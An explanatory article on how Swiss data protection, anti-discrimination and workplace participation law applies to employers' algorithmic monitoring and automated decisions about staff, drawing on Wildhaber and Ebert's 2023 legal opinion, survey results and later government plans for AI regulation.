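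Logs of internet and email use record who did what, when and with whom. Under the FDPIC's guidance, an employer can analyse them anonymously, under pseudonyms or by name, but must reduce the risk by choosing the least intrusive form that serves its purpose. For example, an employer trying to fix an overloaded network rarely needs to know which employees watched videos.

### A score that the manager nearly always follows

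Suppose a parcel company's software gives each driver a monthly score from 0 to 100, based on delivery times and complaints. A regional manager uses the scores to decide which fixed-term contracts to renew. Last year she decided on 200 contracts and departed from the software's ranking four times.

Art. 21 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Here a manager decides, so the company can argue that it need not tell the drivers about an automated decision, hear their views or offer a review. If the software sent out the letters itself, the company would have to do all three. Yet the outcome would have been the same for 196 of the 200 drivers. Because people rarely override a system's suggestion, Wildhaber and Ebert do not consider a person's involvement enough protection.

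The drivers would still have some rights, because the company must observe Art. 19 and the principle of proportionality, and the score must concern their suitability for the job or the performance of the contract. A court could also find that a manager who merely signs a list is not really making the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on the score when deciding about a contract. The judgment does not bind Swiss courts, and the facts differ because the parcel company both calculates the score and makes the decision.

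Wildhaber and Ebert cite two other foreign cases. In April 2023 an Amsterdam court required the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to disclose which factors influenced their automated decisions about drivers, such as the allocation of trips. In the airline case, the labour court of appeal in Hesse held in February 2021 that an employer could not dismiss a flight attendant solely because of a test result without revealing how the algorithm worked. That reasoning would help a Swiss employee less, because Swiss employers generally need no particular reason for an ordinary dismissal.

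On 15 June 2023 the Green group in the Swiss parliament submitted parliamentary initiative 23.438 to close the gap. The proposed Art. 21bis, published on datenrecht.ch, largely copies Art. 21 but applies to decisions based to a significant extent on artificial intelligence. The initiative was still a proposal when Wildhaber and Ebert cited it that November. Such an initiative becomes law only if a parliamentary committee drafts a bill and both chambers pass it.

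The new article would help the drivers less than it seems to. If the score is a simple weighted average, it may not be AI, although it would still count as an ADM system. The company could also avoid the duties by obtaining express consent, which employees may find hard to refuse. The right to human review adds little if the reviewer is the manager who has followed the ranking 196 times. The right to be heard would help more, because a driver could then explain the ice on the road.

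The Bundesamt für Justiz's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024) found that Swiss law already applies to AI but seems to need additions. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided that Switzerland should ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and ordered a draft bill for consultation by the end of 2026. Legal scholars have since discussed whether to extend Art. 21 to partly automated decisions as part of that work.

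### Data about groups

The FADP protects people whose personal data someone processes. According to the Federal Supreme Court's case law, it does not apply to anonymised data as long as the person processing them has no interest in identifying anyone. Wildhaber and Ebert doubt that this is sufficient, because an employer can use aggregated data against employees if it knows which group they belong to. For example, if an anonymous analysis shows that night-shift workers over 50 are often ill, the employer can stop offering them training without knowing which of them were ill.

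They therefore question whether data protection law should cover only identifiable individuals. The problem is real, but their solution is hard to reconcile with Art. 1 of the act, which protects natural persons and not groups. It would also restrict the anonymous analysis that they mention as an alternative for employers who want to study their successful staff. Current law already covers part of the gap, because an employer who applies the group result to a named worker is again processing that worker's personal data.

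### Leaving enforcement to individuals

Employees mostly have to sue on their own to enforce their data protection rights against a private employer. Kasper calls this unrealistic when employers collect data everywhere and link their systems. Wildhaber and Ebert agree, pointing to legal and procedural hurdles that discourage employees.

Even a successful lawsuit can take years. In the Geneva case, the director sued in October 2017 and won in the Federal Supreme Court almost four years later. He received CHF 5,000 for the intrusion into his private messages. The court of first instance had also awarded him CHF 100,000 for overtime, so he had a good reason to sue besides data protection, and he no longer worked for the company. A driver who only wants to correct a score would gain much less from suing and could lose a job they still need.

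The FDPIC can now issue orders, while under the old law it could only make recommendations to private companies. This helps because the FDPIC can act without an employee going to court. But Kasper notes that authorities can often intervene only after a breach.

### Discrimination by algorithms

Scoring can also lead to unequal treatment of groups of employees without anyone intending it. Wildhaber, Lohmann and Kasper examined this problem in *Diskriminierung durch Algorithmen* (2019). The cause may be the design of the model, the way managers use the results, or the data, for example if few women appear in a company's past records. Leaving out sex or nationality does not solve the problem, because seemingly trivial information can stand in for them. At Wildhaber's conference, the lawyer Boris Dzida gave the examples of recruiting software that favours competitive athletes and a personality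 test that rejects people whose answers are unusual because of a mental illness.

Switzerland has no general statute against employment discrimination, but separate laws cover characteristics such as sex and disability. Art. 328 CO protects every employee's personality, so it can also apply in other cases, such as when an employer penalises smokers. But it prohibits only arbitrary decisions that show contempt for the employee's personality, and the employee must be clearly worse off than many colleagues. An employer who merely favours a few people does not breach it.

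This test works poorly for software, because an algorithm that rates part-time workers lower shows no contempt for anyone, and the employees affected see only their own scores. Wildhaber and Ebert add that protection against indirect discrimination is rudimentary and that the sanctions hardly deter employers. The Gender Equality Act makes it easier to prove discrimination in promotion and dismissal, but not in hiring, where the use of analytics grew most in the St. Gallen survey.

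Wildhaber and Ebert cite work by Nadja Braun Binder and colleagues for the more optimistic view that courts could develop Art. 328 to deal with algorithms without a new statute. The Federal Council acknowledged gaps in private-law protection in 2016 but rejected an explicit ban on discrimination.

Wildhaber, Lohmann and Kasper doubt that even a revised discrimination law could deal with algorithms effectively. Wildhaber and Ebert see more promise in data protection and, above all, in collective participation. But data protection can also make discrimination harder to detect. To find out whether a score disadvantages people with a disability, an employer has to know who they are, and it has good reasons under the FADP not to collect that information.

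## Her proposals for giving employees a say

Employees can ask a court to prohibit even a threatened infringement of their rights, but they have to bring the case themselves. Wildhaber's proposals would make employers deal with the risks in advance and involve their staff. In 2021 she published *Big Data in the workplace* with Ebert and Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a labour lawyer at Oxford. According to Universität St. Gallen's *Publikationsverzeichnis*, the article presents "privacy due diligence" as a human rights-based way to protect employees' privacy.

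Due diligence of this kind comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard from 2011. It asks companies to look for harm they may do to people's rights, much as they already look for business risks. In the 2023 legal opinion, Wildhaber and Ebert apply its four steps to ADM systems:

1. The employer identifies and assesses the risks before it develops or introduces a system, and consults employee representatives and experts. It repeats this every year or when something changes. Adding another tool counts as a change, because several systems can do more harm together than separately.
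2. It compares its existing safeguards with the risks and fills the gaps, starting with the most severe harm.
3. It checks whether the safeguards work, using figures and feedback, and tells employees what it has changed in response to their views.
4. It gives employees the assessment and generally publishes it, leaving out confidential technical and commercial details.

In the first step, a company that planned to time deliveries would hear from its drivers that ice slows them down. In the second, it could bar managers from disciplining a driver over a reading without hearing the driver first. It could then count the readings that drivers successfully dispute and publish the number.

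Wildhaber and Ebert consider data protection too narrow for this purpose because its rights belong to individuals, while an ADM system usually affects a whole department. Privacy also supports other rights. For example, employees can hardly organise if their employer can see who talks to whom. AlgorithmWatch CH and syndicom's *Algorithmen am Arbeitsplatz* (2023), a position paper based on the opinion, adds that analysing group data can harm employees whose data was not included. Due diligence covers such cases because it starts from the possible harm, which may concern health or discrimination as well as privacy.

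The main weakness of this approach is that the Guiding Principles do not bind companies. Switzerland has a national action plan to implement them, and employees can ask a contact point at SECO to mediate, but neither gives employees a claim they can enforce in court. The employer also assesses its own system, which it has often bought from a supplier that does not fully disclose what the software measures. Wildhaber and Ebert therefore include a statutory duty of due diligence among their options for reform. Bilić (2025) also supports the idea in *Mitigating Digital Panopticism in the Workplace by Integrating Human Rights Due Diligence*, and combines it with building privacy protection into the technology.

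### From health protection to consultation

Wildhaber and Ebert also examine what say employees already have by law in their 2023 opinion. The position paper names AlgorithmWatch CH and syndicom as clients for that opinion.

The Participation Act leaves most of the detail to other statutes and to agreements. In workplaces with at least 50 employees, staff have the right to elect representatives. In smaller workplaces, and wherever staff have not elected representatives, employees exercise the same rights themselves. A 2020 parliamentary request, reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Postulate Gysi (20.3569)*, wrongly states that the act applies only to companies with 50 or more employees.

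Employees have a right to all the information their representative body needs to do its job. A short, comprehensible description of an ADM system is enough, and the employer can normally keep the source code secret. The right to consultation is narrower, covering health protection at work but not expressly the processing of employees' data. Federal employees are better off because the statute on federal personnel expressly requires consultation before the employer creates or changes a system that processes staff data.

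For the private sector, Wildhaber and Ebert therefore base the duty to consult employees on health protection law. Employers must consult their staff on health protection, which includes the ban on monitoring behaviour because monitoring can affect health. They conclude that an employer must consult its staff about any ADM system it could use to monitor them, even if it plans to use the system for something else. SECO's guidance supports this argument, since it calls for employees to take part in decisions on planning and installing monitoring systems, when they run and how long the employer stores the data.

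Wildhaber and Ebert acknowledge that an employer could argue that a harmless system needs no consultation, because in 2009 the Federal Supreme Court limited the ban to systems liable to impair health or well-being. They reply that the court judges the risk to health by many criteria, and that it makes sense to involve employees in checking them. That is a good reason to consult employees, but it does not show that the law requires it. Their stronger argument is that the Employment Act obliges employers to involve staff in health protection because employers cannot see every risk from outside. An employer who decides alone that a system is harmless may therefore miss risks that employees would have noticed. Even so, they list the question among the uncertainties in the law and suggest that lawmakers settle it.

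Their argument also does not cover systems that monitor nobody at work. Software that sorts job applications, for example, is an ADM system, but the applicants are not yet employees and the software does not monitor their work.

### What an employer must do

To consult employees, an employer must let them make proposals and then discuss the proposals with them before it decides. It must engage with the proposals, not merely note them. If it decides against the employees' objections, it must give reasons. The law does not prescribe a form, but Wildhaber and Ebert advise employers to keep a written record. They did not find a structured version of this procedure at any of the five companies in their case studies.

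Suppose a parcel company wants its drivers' scanners to log the time of every stop. It must consult the drivers before it signs the purchase contract. If they ask it to record the weather as well and to delete the logs after a month, the company may refuse both requests, but it must discuss them first and explain its refusal.

Because the right belongs to the staff as a group, individual drivers cannot waive it in their contracts. Their elected representatives cannot consent to data processing on behalf of an individual driver.

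Swiss employees have no right of co-decision on monitoring, so they cannot block a system, although the law requires their agreement on some questions of working time, such as Sunday work. German employers need the agreement of the works council, the elected body that represents staff, to introduce or use technical devices intended to monitor behaviour or performance. Austrian law also requires the works council's consent for technical systems that monitor employees. A German works council could reject the scanner logs until the company promised not to discipline anyone without a hearing, while Swiss drivers could only ask for that promise. According to Wildhaber and Ebert, Swiss law still meets the standards of the Council of Europe and the International Labour Organization (ILO), and the German and Austrian rules exceed them.

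### Why employees seldom use these rights

In the St. Gallen survey, only 9% of companies consulted their workforce before deciding to buy an analytics system. The personnel department took part in the decision at 90% of companies, management at 81%, IT at 64% and the legal department at 44%.

Unions had little more influence. In 2018, 10.5% of companies involved them in designing or using the tools, while 59.6% brought in consultants and none worked with civil society groups. Wildhaber and Ebert do not say how many companies answered this question. The percentages fit a total of 57, which would mean that only six companies involved a union.

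The 9% figure is probably not too low, because the personnel managers who answered had no reason to hide consultations. The other 91% did not necessarily break the law. Many of the tools were simple questionnaires with no obvious effect on health, and some companies may have consulted staff about a more intrusive tool after choosing it but before using it.

In the case studies, companies mainly involved the employees who would operate a tool, and less often those whose data it would analyse or whose work it would affect. One employee said the company listened to staff but very rarely acted on their feedback.

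An employer that ignores the right to consultation faces little risk, because the Participation Act contains no sanctions. Parliament left them out deliberately, and Wildhaber and Ebert agree with critics who call the act a toothless tiger. Employees can report a breach to the labour inspectorate, but this usually has no consequences. Employees without an elected representation can sue only if they all do so together, so a single unwilling colleague can prevent the case. Scholars disagree about whether an elected representation can itself sue, and Wildhaber and Ebert think it should be able to. Unions can ask a court to declare that an employer disregarded participation rights, but they have no right of their own to be consulted within a company.

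Representatives also put their own jobs at risk. The Federal Supreme Court held in 2012 that an employer may dismiss them for economic reasons, a ruling that scholars and the ILO have criticised. Many companies also do not know what rights the act gives their staff.

Collective agreements, which unions negotiate with one employer or a whole industry, could close some of these gaps, but most only refer to the general health and safety rules. A few, such as the agreement for the mechanical and electrical engineering industries, have a clause on monitoring, though these clauses mostly repeat the statute.

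### Options for reform

Wildhaber and Ebert offer their proposals as a selection of possible measures. The table sets the main ones against the problems they address.

| Problem | Proposed option |
|---|---|
| It is unclear which systems affect health | State in law or official guidance that every ADM system capable of monitoring employees does |
| Employees get too little usable information | Specify what the employer must explain, including expected effects and risks |
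| Companies need not have an elected representation | Make one compulsory above a threshold, such as 50, 100 or 250 employees |
| Representatives lack technical knowledge | Give them a right to call in experts, as in Germany |
| Employees cannot block a system | Introduce co-decision on ADM systems |
| The Participation Act has no sanctions | Turn it into a public-law statute with fines |
| The representation may be unable to sue | Let it sue on behalf of groups of employees, and settle who pays |

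Wildhaber and her co-authors are firmer about what the law should achieve than about how. They write that it must oblige employers to inform staff collectively, and that rights to information and consultation must apply when an employer develops, buys, configures or uses a system, and when later changes are likely to worsen working conditions. Changes matter because an employer can acquire monitoring functions with ordinary office software, without having decided to buy a monitoring system. Swissinfo's *Swiss employees less protected from AI risks than in the EU* reports that Microsoft Teams can produce statistics on meeting attendance and presence at the computer, and that such functions are often active in Switzerland.

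Clarifying the official guidance would be the easiest step, since it needs no act of parliament, but guidance does not bind the courts. Letting employee representatives sue would achieve little by itself if a court could only declare that the employer should have consulted them. AlgorithmWatch CH and syndicom demanded several of these options and went further on sanctions. They want penalties that a company cannot just budget for, and suggest banning the use of systems introduced without the required consultation. A ban would put more pressure on employers than a modest fine, because a company that skipped the consultation could not use the system it had bought.

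Wildhaber and Ebert reject mandatory co-determination at board level, which would give employees a legal right to take part in company-wide decisions, but they don't object to companies introducing it voluntarily. Two unions each have a seat on the board of Swiss Post, and Swisscom must also give its staff appropriate representation. Swissinfo uses board representation as its example of how German employees take part in decisions, but a works council has more direct influence over a particular monitoring system because it can withhold consent. Wildhaber and Ebert include this kind of co-decision among their options.

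They recommend that employers and unions try to reach agreements before anyone revises the law. Negotiators know the company or industry, can act faster than parliament and can adapt the rules to a particular technology. Collective bargaining also makes up for the individual employee's weak position.

Their example is Swisscom, which agreed on "smart data" principles with its unions. The collective agreement makes these principles and the staff appraisal systems subject to employee participation. Swisscom employees can therefore rely on the agreement without first having to show that an appraisal system affects their health.

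It is doubtful that many other companies would follow. An agreement normally binds only the employers that sign it or belong to an association that signs it, and an employer that wants to monitor its staff closely has little reason to sign. Wildhaber and Ebert found that existing agreements seldom go beyond the statute, and they recommend raising awareness of what agreements could do. This would help where nobody has thought of negotiating about data, but a hostile employer would be more likely to negotiate if the law already gave its staff stronger rights.

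### The response of government and employers

The Federal Council had also favoured agreements three years before the opinion appeared. In June 2020 Barbara Gysi, a Social Democratic member of the National Council, parliament's larger chamber, submitted postulate 20.3569. This was a request for the government to examine and report on how companies respected employees' rights when they digitalised work, how participation could improve, and whether monitoring needed clearer statutory rules. Gysi argued that constant monitoring increased stress and that employers very rarely involved staff when they used monitoring tools.

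In August 2020 the Federal Council recommended rejecting the postulate because it thought employers and unions should settle the details in collective agreements. Gianola (2024) reports in *Mitbestimmung und Mitarbeitendenrechte bei der Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt* that the National Council wrote the postulate off in June 2022 because it had not dealt with it within two years. Wildhaber and Ebert list it as rejected, but parliament never voted it down. Two earlier proposals to strengthen participation, from 2011 and 2016, had also failed.

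In the same reply, the Federal Council wrote that employers must take the right to participation into account when they adopt measures to protect health from monitoring. Wildhaber and Ebert cite this to support their argument for consultation. The government therefore accepted that the right exists but saw no need to examine whether employees can use it. The survey results were a reason to examine this, since few companies consulted their staff and few agreements made up for the lack of consultation.

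Employers objected to a stricter Participation Act before the opinion was written. Wildhaber and Ebert cite Derrer Belladore's chapter in a 2009 volume on how employers and unions saw the act. Derrer Belladore criticised the idea of tightening it through fines and public law. Some employers are nevertheless preparing for stricter rules. A data governance lawyer at Swisscom told Swissinfo that the company would not use any AI system prohibited by EU law and carefully checks AI for personnel decisions in advance. Swisscom still relies on people for recruiting because it fears that software would overlook good candidates.

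### Wildhaber on AI since 2024, and the government's plans

Wildhaber said it was urgent to think about regulating AI in Switzerland in a French-language newspaper interview of March 2024, listed in Universität St. Gallen's *Outreach Presse*. The next day, the justice minister, Beat Jans, spoke at a conference on AI regulation at her university.

In August 2024 she told Swissinfo that Swiss employers usually do not consult their staff when they introduce AI, although it often affects health and safety. Her examples were psychological distress, burnout from the pressure to produce more, and the feeling of "being watched". She thought employers could reduce many of the risks by involving employees more in decisions, which would also build trust and make people more willing to accept new systems. She also thought employees were right to fear losing their jobs to AI, and advised them to learn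 how to use it.

The first two of her health examples go beyond surveillance. If a text generator halves the time a presentation takes and the employer then asks for twice as many, employees may suffer even though no one is watching them. The opinion's argument starts from monitoring, so it does not clearly cover this case. An employee would have to rely on the general right to consultation on health and show that the heavier workload was a health matter.

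In February 2025, the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention but not to copy the EU's AI Act, which sets strict rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. According to syndicom's *Mitwirkungsrechte der Arbeitnehmenden stärken! Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz mit Rechenschaftspflicht regulieren* (2025), the government's own legal analysis was more favourable to employees. It described a separate right to information and participation on AI as sensible because the Participation Act is so general, and recommended adopting at least the EU's specific rules for employment, such as those on recruitment and on analysing emotions at work.

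This is close to what Wildhaber and Ebert had proposed, and it comes from the Federal Office of Justice, which has no stake in the dispute between employers and unions. But it is a recommendation, and the Federal Council did not commit itself to a new right for employees by deciding to ratify the convention. The union syndicom expected any changes to take effect about two years after the draft bill, which is due by the end of 2026, and it fears that much of the analysis will be out of date by then. It wants any new participation rights to be mandatory in small and medium-sized companies too, which the St. Gallen survey hardly covered.
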